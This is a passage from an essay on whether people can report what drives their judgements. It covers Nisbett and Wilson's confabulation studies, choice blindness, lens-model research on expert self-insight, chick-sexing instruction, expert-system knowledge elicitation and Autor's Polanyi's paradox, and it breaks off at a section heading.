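Nisbett and Wilson found the most famous evidence for this view by accident, after they had tried and failed to influence shoppers' opinions of clothes by changing how the clothes smelled. In one of these studies, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. They gave reasons such as the knit, the weave or the sheerness, and nobody mentioned the position without prompting. When the interviewer asked whether the position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no. A study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found that people favoured the right-most.

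In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, the average share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said Tide, students said that it was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could remember nearly all the pairs.

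This result does less to discredit the students' explanations than it seems to. If 10% would have given the expected answer without learning the word pairs, they make up about half of the students who gave it after learning them. A student who said that his mother used Tide may have been one of them. For the others, "ocean" may have prompted the answer only because they already knew Tide from home. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people may often have been right that something else mattered more.

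People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect. In one study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib did not make the passage any less moving, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. In another study, noise from a power saw outside the room did not change people's ratings of a film, yet 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. A blurred picture did not affect the ratings either, and most people correctly said it had not.

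Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong about what influenced them, so these studies cannot show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They also predicted the results badly, since most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect.

### Do people know more than observers?

People who are wrong about their reasons might still be introspecting, but badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared participants' reports with guesses by observers who had only read a description of the situation. They describe such comparisons for several experiments, though not for the stocking experiment. The observers' guesses closely resembled the participants' reports, including the mistakes.

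The most detailed comparison comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read an application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how each factor had affected each rating. The true effect of a factor was the average rating with it minus the average rating without it. Observers, who never saw the application, answered questions such as how much more or less they would like someone if she were attractive.

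| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, and the observers were just as accurate about it, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on the same general theories, which happened to be right about intelligence. They proposed counting a correct report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

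That seems a good standard, but this experiment was a poor test of it. Each correlation compares averages for only five factors. With five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a value of 0.14 is very weak evidence about whether the readers were accurate.

Averages can also hide what individuals know. Suppose the applicant's looks raised half the readers' ratings by two points and did not affect the other half, and every reader correctly reported the effect on their own rating. The average effect and the average report would both be one point. An observer who guessed one point for everybody would match the average without knowing whose ratings the applicant's looks had changed.

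In 1978 Smith and Miller reanalysed the experiment and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. They argued that several of the other studies had used inappropriate statistical tests too. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that made it impossible to refute, and had defined causes so that participants could not have access to them.

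The design of the experiments best illustrates the complaint about causes. A researcher finds an effect by comparing two groups, but each participant belongs to only one. To report the effect on herself, a participant would have to know how she would have responded in the other group. The complaint that Nisbett and Wilson's claim cannot be refuted is only partly fair. A wrong report counts against introspection, while a right one might only reflect a theory that happened to be correct. But their own standard suggests that the claim would be refuted if people reported on themselves more accurately than well-informed observers could.

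### Was position the right thing to ask about?

In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks describe a fair test of awareness. Researchers should ask about information that actually affected the choice, ask as soon as possible, and give people the same cues they had when they chose. They should also keep out anything that could affect the report without having affected the choice, such as a fear of looking foolish.

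The interviewers asked about the stockings straight away, so delay was not a problem. But Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Bortolotti (2017) also notes in *Stranger than Fiction* that Newell and Shanks doubt that position determined the choices at all.

Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers favoured the right-most stockings because they hold off choosing the first garments they see in favour of later ones. Imagine a shopper who looks from left to right, compares each pair with the best so far, and keeps the later one if she can't tell them apart. She ends up with the right-most pair, but would have chosen the left-most if she had started from the other end. If the interviewer asks whether position affected her, she can sincerely say no. It would be fairer to ask how she compared the pairs and what she did when two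 seemed equal.

Researchers could test this explanation by having people inspect the stockings from right to left. Even if it is correct, it only partly excuses the shopper, because she said she liked the knit and didn't mention choosing the pair she had inspected later when two seemed equally good.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics who cite the stocking case wrongly expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a mental process, when its proper target is the process itself. They also confuse introspecting on a decision with reasoning about it or remembering it. On this view, the shopper might know that she compared the pairs and settled on the last one without knowing what made it seem best. If she later gives a bad explanation, her reasoning or her memory may be at fault.

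This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but a weaker defence of reports. The registrar wants to know what made the doctor refer the girl. If the doctor cannot find the cause by introspection, it does not help the registrar much to learn that introspection was never meant to find it.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a way to check some explanations of a choice without working out what had caused it. An experimenter showed people photographs of two faces and asked which they found more attractive. He then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had picked it. In some trials he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

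People missed most of the switches and explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Some mentioned a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have, so that feature could not have moved them to choose it. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Explanations for switched and unswitched choices were much alike in how emotional, specific and certain they were.

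People can also give reasons for opinions they never expressed. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (Keeling, 2018) describes a 2012 study in which people rated their agreement with moral statements from 1 to 9. The experimenters secretly reversed two of the statements and read them back as the participants' own views. 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, so the share of all reversals accepted could be as low as 35%. Two people who had agreed that an action might be permissible even if it could harm the innocent were asked to explain the opposite view, and both said that the innocent should not get hurt.

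Someone who accepts the wrong photograph may still have registered that something was off. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) presents evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they can detect a switch covertly. A Lund University thesis by Vogel gives some evidence that people aren't just too polite to mention the switch, since they still missed false feedback when they had been told to look for it.

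Choice blindness does not show that people were wrong about their reasons for the choices they really made. They might have introspected correctly on ordinary trials and invented reasons only when the photographs were switched. They might also have taken the question to mean "What do you like about this face?", which they could answer truthfully while looking at the wrong photograph. But if true and invented explanations sound the same, a listener cannot tell which kind she is hearing.

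### What counts as confabulation?

Psychologists also use "confabulation" for a symptom of certain memory disorders. Bortolotti describes a man with brain damage, whom she calls Henry. He says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. When asked how he already has four children, he says they are adopted, which is also untrue. Henry is filling a gap in his memory with something that seems plausible to him, rather than lying.

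In the everyday kind, someone sincerely gives an ill-founded explanation of her own choice without realising that it is ill-founded. Bortolotti does not require the explanation to be false, because a person with no good evidence might hit on the truth by luck. She imagines three shoppers who each choose the right-most stockings and say that they were the brightest:

- Sylvia believes that they are the brightest, and chooses them for that reason. Her belief is false but her explanation is correct, so she is not confabulating.
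- Roberto chooses them because of their position, and brightness plays no part. He is confabulating.
- Swati also chooses them because of their position, but she thinks the interviewer is asking what would justify the choice. She offers a justifying reason, though a bad one, since the stockings are all equally bright.

Bortolotti thinks most people in the stocking study were like Roberto, but allows that some may have been like Sylvia or Swati. Researchers cannot tell these groups apart by their answers alone. They might distinguish people like Sylvia from people like Roberto by asking participants to rate each pair's brightness before choosing. They could identify people like Swati by asking explicitly what made the difference and saying that it need not be a good reason.

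The confident explanations in the face experiment suggest that hesitation is at best an unreliable sign of confabulation. Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, point out that people often seem unsure when they confabulate. One man who had taken more electric shock than average began his explanation with "Gee, I don't really know". Fiala and Nichols admit that their evidence is anecdotal.

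Keeling cites studies in which people confabulated in writing even though the researchers had told them that nobody would read their answers. This counts against the simple explanation that people confabulate because they are embarrassed to say "I don't know". She thinks people want to have met a standard of rationality that requires them to know their reasons for their own attitudes. This would explain why they offer reasons and not causes such as their upbringing. Another possible explanation is that people infer a cause in their own case just as they would in someone else's, as Nisbett and Wilson thought, and that reasons come to mind first.

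#### Can confabulation be good for people?

Bortolotti argues that confabulation can have benefits as well as costs. The cost is that people adopt further unfounded beliefs, as when Roberto comes to think that the stockings he chose are brighter than the others. But he does not know about the effect of position, so he could not have given a better explanation. Giving a reason also helps him see himself as competent and largely coherent, more than saying "I don't know" would. Bortolotti cites psychological evidence that people who see themselves this way are better at acquiring and using information, and persist more with their goals. Confabulating may therefore help people learn, even though nobody does it for that purpose.

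This is plausible, but the argument works only if confabulation noticeably affects how competent people feel, and showing that feeling competent is useful does not show that it does. The benefits also go to the speaker, while some of the harm falls on the listener. The doctor who wrongly cites the girl's fast breathing may feel more competent for having a reason, but he misleads the registrar about his next referral, which he would not have done by saying "I don't know".

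### Reporting thoughts instead of causes

In a 1980 article, *Verbal Reports as Data*, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave a more hopeful account of what people can report, which they developed in a 1984 book. Hurlburt (1990) explains in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy* that they thought two kinds of report came closest to people's actual thinking. One is the concurrent report, in which someone thinks aloud while doing a task. The other is the retrospective report, in which she says what she remembers thinking, and it works best immediately after the task, while much of the information is still in short-term memory.

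Someone multiplying 17 by 6 in her head might say aloud "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two". She is already thinking about those numbers, so she only has to put them into words. If someone asks why she split 17 into 10 and 7, she may have to guess, because the reason may never have entered her mind. If they ask a week later, she may not even remember the numbers. The example fits Polanyi's premise that people can tell only what they attend to.

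On this account, people could be expected to do badly in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. They answered promptly, often within seconds, but they were asked what had caused their response, not what they had been thinking. The two sides also disagree less than they first seem to. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people might do better if researchers interrupted them during a process, told them to pay attention to it, or coached them.

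In Hurlburt's research, people noted what they were experiencing when a beep sounded and later described it to him. Describing one second of experience could take half an hour. People often reported experiencing several things at once, such as a picture and some words, so Hurlburt doubts that thinking aloud can capture what goes on in someone's mind.

He does not ask people to explain their experiences. If a beep had sounded as the doctor looked at the girl, the doctor might have reported a thought about pneumonia and a feeling of alarm. That report could describe his experience accurately without mentioning her eyelids, and it would not show whether the thought had affected his decision or only accompanied it.

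### Choosing homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) gives the best recent evidence that people can report what moved them. In two of its studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. After choosing, people in all three studies reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. Each study had between 235 and 251 people after exclusions.

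The researchers needed something to check these reports against, so they estimated each person's weights from her choices. In the standard model, the value of home A is

V(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

where each a is how A scores on one attribute, usually from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute, from −1 to 1. The probability that she chooses A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

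where a higher β means that she chooses the more valuable home more consistently.

For example, she might care only about size, with a weight of 0.75, and the kitchen, with a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.715. Home B scores 0.4 and 0.9, so its value is 0.48. If β is 4, she should choose A about 72% of the time. The researchers inferred the weights that best accounted for her choices.

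Not everyone chooses in this way. Some people look at only one attribute, some treat every attribute they care about as equally important, and some note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Allowing for these shortcuts gave six possible methods, and Morris and colleagues estimated which one each person had used. Only about 40% of people used the standard method, which earlier research had assumed everyone used. The researchers also tested their procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

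People's reports matched the estimated weights well. The correlation within each person averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of those choosing homes had used a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a perfect score. Excluding people who used a single attribute, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films. People were worse at identifying their method. Between 35% and 47% got it completely right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

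Most specialists did not expect this result. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, the mean answer was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80.

To test whether people knew more about their own choices than an outsider could work out, the researchers gave each observer all the choices of one earlier participant. The observers reported the weights and method they thought that person had used, and earned more money for greater accuracy. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers' own. They were also worse at identifying the method. Nisbett and Wilson had asked for this person-by-person comparison, and in this study people did know more about their own choices than observers did.

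People who correctly reported what moved them to choose may not have known it by introspection. A person might have inferred it from other choices she remembered making, or from her own theory about what she likes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. She might also have decided at the start to pick the larger home and remembered that decision. Nisbett and Wilson would call that knowledge of an intention, which they always allowed people to have, rather than knowledge of a mental process. The distinction hardly matters to someone who needs to predict her next choice.

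The more important limitation is that the study could detect only the influence of the nine attributes named in the table, because the questions and the model covered the same nine. If something else had influenced people, it would have been missing from both their reports and the estimated weights, and the two could still have agreed. For example, the researchers excluded people who had chosen the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time, and randomised which home appeared on which side. This was sensible for estimating weights, but it means that the study did not test whether people would notice an influence of position, like the one Nisbett and Wilson found with the stockings.

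### When are reports accurate?

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are sometimes right about what moved them. Someone who is hit by a stranger, for example, will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. They expected reports to be accurate when the factor that mattered comes easily to mind and is a plausible cause, and when there are few other plausible causes.

In a typical learning experiment, participants said whatever words came to mind, and began to say more plural nouns when the experimenter murmured "uh-huh" after each one. Early researchers reported that participants did not realise why, but later ones questioned them more thoroughly and found that everyone who had learnt the pattern was aware of it. The connection was easy to notice, since the murmur was almost the only thing that happened and approval is an obvious reason to repeat something. When two other researchers disguised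 the connection by letting participants believe that they themselves were the experimenters, the participants did not notice it even when questioned at length.

Nisbett and Wilson also listed factors they expected people to overlook, including the order or position of the options, tone of voice and other nonverbal behaviour, things that failed to happen, and small causes of large effects. Two of the doctor's factors fit this list, the girl's eyelids as a nonverbal cue and her not smiling as something that failed to happen. He is more likely to mention her mother's remark, whether or not it made a difference, because it is easier to remember and an obvious reason for concern.

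The list may be too pessimistic in places. Psychologists have generally assumed that people cannot introspect on basic biases in how they see, but *Introspecting visual biases* (Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips, 2026) reports that people could do so for three well-known ones.

The homes experiment met most of Nisbett and Wilson's conditions. The attributes were few, plainly labelled and obviously relevant. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, asked for their reports straight after the choices, and listed the possible answers. The doctor had none of this help when the registrar asked him about the girl.

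Even with that help, some people described their choices almost perfectly while others did worse than chance. Morris and colleagues measured people's reasoning ability, their attention and how well they thought they understood themselves, but none of these reliably predicted who would be accurate.

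## How much of an expert's judgement can be recovered from outside?

If the doctor cannot reliably say what influenced him, the registrar could study his decisions instead. Psychologists call this policy capturing, or judgement analysis. A researcher collects many judgements by one person and records the cues in each case, meaning the information the person could have used. She uses regression to find the weights that best predict the judgements from the cues, then asks the person how much each cue mattered. Self-insight is how closely the stated weights match the fitted ones. The study of people choosing homes to rent used a version of this method.

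Suppose a researcher writes descriptions of 100 children with coughs, and the doctor rates from 0 to 100 how strongly he would want to refer each one. Her regression might give

rating = 10 + 40 × (half-closed eyelids) + 25 × (no smile) + 2 × (fast breathing)

where each sign counts as 1 if the child has it and 0 if not. A child with all three signs would get a rating of 77, and the same child without the fast breathing would get 75. If the doctor says he relies mainly on fast breathing, the researcher has good evidence that he is wrong. The registrar, who had seen only one referral, had none.

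The researcher has to choose the cases carefully. If the children with half-closed eyelids were always the ones breathing fast, the researcher could not tell from a regression which sign the doctor was using. Signs of illness tend to occur together, so researchers often invent cases in which they don't, and some of the invented patients are unlike any real child. Whoever writes "half-closed eyelids" in a description has also already spotted that sign for the doctor, so the regression can recover how he weighs the signs but not how he spots them on a child's face.

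### The lens model

The fitted weights show what the doctor responds to, but not whether he is right to respond to it. To study both, researchers use the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. They run two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the expert's judgements and one to predict what actually happened. An equation from 1964 connects the two:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

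| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Achievement: the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes | 0.68 |
| G | Matching: the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions | 0.9 |
| Rₑ | Predictability: how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes | 0.8 |
| Rₛ | Consistency: how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgements | 0.85 |
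| C | The correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained | 0.2 |

In the example, the first part of the equation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.612, and the second is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.527, or about 0.063. They add up to 0.675, so about nine-tenths of the expert's accuracy comes from weighing the listed cues in a simple way.

The rest comes from C. Suppose the doctor rates some children as more ill than the regression predicts, and those children turn out to be more ill. He must be responding to something valid that the regression lacks. It could be an unlisted cue, such as the mother's remark, or a combination of listed cues, if half-closed eyelids worry him only in a child who will not smile. C therefore measures valid knowledge that the linear model misses, whether or not the doctor could state it.

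C can be low even if he has such knowledge, because chance dilutes it. Suppose the extra knowledge accounts for a quarter of the variation in his ratings that the regression leaves unexplained, and for a tenth of the unexplained variation in how ill the children turn out to be. If the rest of the unexplained variation is chance, C is √(0.25 × 0.1), or only about 0.16. C can also miss some of the influence of an unlisted cue that tends to occur with a listed one. If mothers make worried remarks mostly about children with half-closed eyelids, the regression attributes some of the remark's influence to the eyelids. And a sign that is decisive in one child in a thousand will barely change C.

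C also doesn't capture factors that influence the doctor but carry no information about the child. If he refers more children when he is tired, his tiredness lowers Rₛ but doesn't show up in C.

Rₛ has a similar weakness. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) divide the variation in a person's judgements into a systematic part, which the cues predict, and an unsystematic part, which they call error. But some of that error may come from a consistent rule whose form the regression cannot capture. A doctor might refer every child who has half-closed eyelids or will not smile, and nobody else. If each sign occurs independently in half of the cases, Rₛ is only about 0.82, even though he always follows his rule. The researcher can check for this by repeating some cases without telling the doctor. If he makes the same decision both times, the regression is missing something systematic.

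Doherty and colleagues accept that a fitted model need not correspond to anything in the judge's thinking, but say that hundreds of studies have found such models useful anyway. This possible mismatch hardly affects predictions of the doctor's next referral, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to interpret the model's weights as his reasons.

### Five decades of lens-model studies

The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgements. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, predictability 0.79 and consistency 0.80, while C was only 0.05. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its averages may differ.

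The low average for C is partly a product of how researchers designed the experiments. Many papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth counted these missing values as zero. This was reasonable because when an experimenter generates the outcomes from the listed cues, there is nothing else for a judge to know. C averaged 0.13 when judges had to identify or assess the cues themselves, against 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. It averaged 0.17 for experts, against 0.03 for novices. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that judges who had to find their own cues relied on information the investigators had left out.

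Putting the experts' averages into the equation gives a rough estimate of how much each part contributes to their accuracy. With G at 0.68, Rₑ at 0.74, Rₛ at 0.83 and C at 0.17, the listed cues contribute about 0.42 and everything else about 0.06. On these figures, an outside account of an expert leaves out the source of only about an eighth of the accuracy.

The fitted model can outperform the person it describes. In the worked example, a program that applied the expert's own weights with perfect consistency would achieve G × Rₑ = 0.72, against her 0.675. It would miss whatever C contributes but avoid her lapses. She would do better than the program only if C exceeded about 0.34. Across the pooled studies, the models averaged 0.64 and the people 0.55. The models did better in every category of task and judge that Karelaia and Hogarth examined, though by less when the judges were experienced.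 Karelaia and Hogarth calculated these figures from the same judgements used to fit the models, and they note that only new cases could properly test the advantage. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which covers 31 studies, objects that earlier reviews had not properly corrected for problems such as measurement error.

### Do experts know their own weights?

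In a 1971 review of research on judgement, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that people overstate the importance of minor cues and understate how much they rely on a few major ones. A doctor asked to divide 100 points among eight cues according to their importance might spread them fairly evenly, even though two of the cues predict nearly all his judgements.

Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, found a similar pattern among British general practitioners. She modelled each doctor's prescribing decisions and judgements of heart-disease risk separately. The doctors could take only a limited amount of information into account, and they tended to overrate certain cues. Harries tested and rejected two explanations for the mismatch between what the doctors said and what her models showed. One was that the doctors knew their own policies but could not state them,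 and the other was that the mismatch came from using linear models. The cues the doctors said they relied on were closer to the information they had chosen to look at than to the information that affected their decisions.

We would expect this kind of mistake if people report what they attend to. A doctor who takes every child's temperature can truthfully say that he always checks it, and may conclude that it matters to him, even if the reading never changes what he does. Harries also found support for a second source of error, which is that doctors describe how the decision should ideally be made. They then give justifying reasons when the researcher asked for factors.

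Doctors are right about some of what influences their decisions. Evans, Harries and Dennis found that doctors were generally less likely to treat overweight people, and most of them said this was their policy. But doctors sometimes ignored risk factors they understood well. Evans and colleagues think that combining so many risks is too complex to do intuitively. Such a doctor lists a factor because he knows it matters medically, but doesn't manage to use it when he decides.

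Asking people to state numerical weights may also be an unfair test of self-insight. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, had judges pick out their own policies from a set. People could often do this even though the weights they stated poorly matched those fitted to their decisions. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports less encouraging results from 32 general practitioners, who tried to identify themselves among descriptions of their own and their colleagues' prescribing. They were no better at identifying the policy they had stated themselves than the one inferred from their decisions. If people do not recognise even their own statements especially well, a failure to recognise the inferred policy is weak evidence that they lack insight into it.

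Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that all these tests compare two models, one that researchers infer from the judgements and one they get by asking. Either can be inaccurate. If every child in the researcher's descriptions has a temperature between 37 and 38 °C, temperature will get a tiny weight in the inferred model. The doctor may still say that temperature is very important to him, because he is thinking of children at 40 °C. His answer would then be accurate about his practice, even though it doesn't match how he judged those 100 descriptions.

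Researchers disagree about whether it helps to show people their fitted weights. Doherty and colleagues say this teaches complex tasks much better than telling people the outcomes. Karelaia and Hogarth found no sign that either kind of feedback helped, and people learnt most from information about how the cues actually relate to the outcome. Part of the disagreement may be about terms, since some researchers count information about the task as part of feedback on weights.

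### A minute's instruction in chick sexing

Policy capturing works only if someone can list the cues. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how an expert helped the researchers find one. For almost twenty years, the psychologist Irving Biederman had occasionally looked at a published figure showing the genital area of day-old chicks without working out how the males differed from the females. The researchers watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in each picture. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead. They compared the circled areas and saw that the bump bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched the difference, and Carlson agreed that it was the one that mattered.

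To find out how much of the skill this captured, they asked 36 students and university staff who knew nothing about chicks to sort 18 pictures, half of them male. One group then spent about a minute reading a single page on where to find the bump and how to interpret its shape. According to the page, males look round, like a ball or a watermelon, while females look flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. All 36 then sorted the pictures again in a new order. Five professionals, who had worked full time for an average of 24 years, sorted the same pictures once.

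| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the page | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who read nothing | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | – |

The novices had not become better chick sexers than the professionals. The figure's creator had chosen pictures of rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press the bump and watch it change shape. Professionals estimated their best accuracy on the job at about 99%. They never misjudged the most common types in the pictures, and if the scores were weighted by how often each type occurs, the professionals would have scored 84% and the instructed novices 90%.

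The pattern of mistakes is better evidence than the scores. Before the instructions, novices and professionals mostly found different pictures hard, with a correlation of 0.21. A minute later, after the instructions, the correlation was 0.82. The novices had started to make the professionals' mistakes, which suggests that both groups were now using the same cue. The figure is imprecise because it comes from 18 pictures and five professionals, but the change is large.

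Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that expert sexers claim to have no idea how they decide in many cases. They may be sincere, but they were wrong if they inferred that nobody could explain their decisions. Some of the sexers Biederman and Shiffrar consulted already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". None remembered seeing simple diagrams during training, unlike the students in Martin's history. Much of the skill was therefore tacit only in Neuweg's weak sense, since an observer could state it. But the observer needed the expert's help. Biederman had the pictures for years and made no progress until Carlson showed him where to look.

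The page of instructions left out the rare types. Sexers told the researchers that they reached 95% accuracy in about two and a half months but needed two to six years to reach their best, much of it spent learning configurations they seldom saw. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers recognise each of these configurations individually, because the shape of the bump is not apparent in them. They suggest that an album of labelled pictures would speed up the learning, though they did not make one. The knowledge missing from the instructions therefore looks more like a long list than something nobody could state. Handling the chick is a separate skill, which the novices had not practised.

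The researchers also chose a favourable task, because one simple contrast in shape is enough to decide most cases. They report a similar result with tanks, where a reader needs only one sentence about the back of the turret to sort seven NATO and Warsaw Pact models. Doctors have found no such contrast for recognising sick children. If the look of illness depends on many cues that each matter a little, a page of instructions would recover much less of a doctor's judgement.

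### Getting experts to name the cues

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers tried to extract knowledge from experts on a large scale to build expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules to reach the conclusion an expert would. MYCIN, built at Stanford, used several hundred such rules to suggest which bacteria were causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. Engineers had to get the rules by interviewing specialists, which took longer than writing the software that applied them. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

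An expert asked to state his rules in the abstract tends to give the textbook ones, and he does not mention an exception until a case reminds him of it. An exception may conflict with the rules the engineers already have, so each one they add makes the next harder to check. Some answers cannot become rules at all. Yu and Zhao (2026) complain in *4D-ARE* that the standard methods assume experts can make their knowledge fully explicit, but that an expert asked how he knows the cause of a problem may say, "I just see the pattern". Their own remedy is preliminary, and they have not yet tested it rigorously.

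Interviewers get further by asking about cases. The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly devised in the 1950s, draws out the dimensions a person uses without supplying a list. The interviewer might name three children the doctor has seen and ask how two of them were alike and different from the third. He might say that two were "not interested in me" while the third "watched what I was doing". He then rates all the children he remembers on a scale between those two descriptions, say from 1 to 5, and the interviewer names another three. After ten or fifteen rounds, she has a table of the children's ratings on each dimension. If the ratings on one dimension closely match his decisions to refer, she has a candidate cue that she might never have thought of. She then needs to test whether it affects his decisions, using a policy-capturing study, because he may not use every difference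 he can name.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice and decide as they work. In a common form, the expert recalls a difficult incident and the interviewer takes him through it moment by moment, asking what he saw, what else he considered, and what a beginner would have missed. The last question is useful because it gets him to mention things that seem too obvious to say.

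Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose a related method that starts from failures. Suppose a company tells its staff to sympathise with an upset customer before discussing a solution. This usually works, but it infuriates a customer who only wants to know how much she will get back. Comparing the two cases shows that the rule does not cover whether the customer needs acknowledgement or a remedy. A good pair of cases differs in only one respect that matters, so that the expert can identify it. Li and Zhao offer no evidence yet that their version works better than the older ones, and they warn that people may conceal their failures if the company keeps a lasting record of who made them.

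Experts leave out a lot when they describe their work unaided. Richard Clark and his colleagues compared surgeons' unaided descriptions of how to insert a shunt into the femoral artery with a fuller account obtained by cognitive task analysis, and found that the unaided descriptions omitted well over half of it. Because the fuller account also came from what surgeons said, the comparison shows how much more they could say with help, but not how much they still left out.

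This is compatible with the research on self-insight, in which doctors claimed to use more cues than they did, because the two kinds of study set different tasks. Doctors who are given a list of cues have to say how much each one matters, and they tend to credit cues that make little difference. Surgeons have to produce the list themselves, and they do not think of most of what belongs on it.

### Polanyi's paradox

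In 2014 the economist David Autor applied the problem to employment in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. Programmers could automate a task only if they could specify how to do it, so tasks that people perform tacitly were hard to automate. Autor used this to explain why computers had replaced many workers in the middle of the wage scale, whose jobs followed set procedures, while employment had been stronger at both ends. Managers and professionals at the top rely on judgement and persuasion, while cleaners and cooks at the bottom rely on seeing, moving and adapting to their surroundings.

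Autor saw two ways for engineers to work around the problem. They could simplify the surroundings until the machine needed little judgement, as factories do, or they could have the machine infer the rule from examples. He was sceptical about how much the second approach could achieve.

Learning from examples resembles policy capturing on a vast scale. In policy capturing, a researcher might fit three weights to signs he has named. Engineers might instead give a program many thousands of photographs of children, each labelled with a doctor's judgement, and let it adjust millions of weights until its answers agree with the doctor's. Nobody has to know, before or after, that eyelids matter. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had learnt partly from records of earlier games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Strong players often cannot say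 why a move is good, but the programmers did not need them to, and the program did not have to choose its moves the way they did.

Autor's explanation of the past can still be right, because it concerns decades in which programmers mostly did have to write the rules. But by 2026 his forecast has lost its main support, because language models now converse fluently and write working programs without anyone having stated the rules. So if nobody can state how to do a job, that is no longer a good reason to expect that people will keep it. We can't infer from this how many jobs will go, because that also depends on costs, demand and who is liable for mistakes.

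A weaker version of the paradox still holds, because a program can learn from examples only what they reveal. Li and Zhao cite a hospital study in which several AI tools scored well for accuracy but disappointed the organisation until managers faced the gap between experts' formal conclusions and their practical know-how. They argue that when a company gives an AI system its written procedures, it usually leaves out the exceptions that experienced staff know. The coding agent that broke two of a project's unwritten conventions failed in the same way.

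Even where learning from examples succeeds, it may not help the registrar understand the doctor. A program trained on his referrals might accurately predict which children he will refer next, including the ones he refers by mistake. She could use its predictions without learning that he looks at the children's eyelids.

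## What happens when an agent is made to put its reasons into words?

The registrar rarely has a program trained on the doctor's referrals. She usually has to rely on what he tells her, and he may have only a minute to say it. His judgement can depend on dozens of cues, so his report is a compressed message. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, describes the limit on how much such a message can convey.

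### The report as a compressed message

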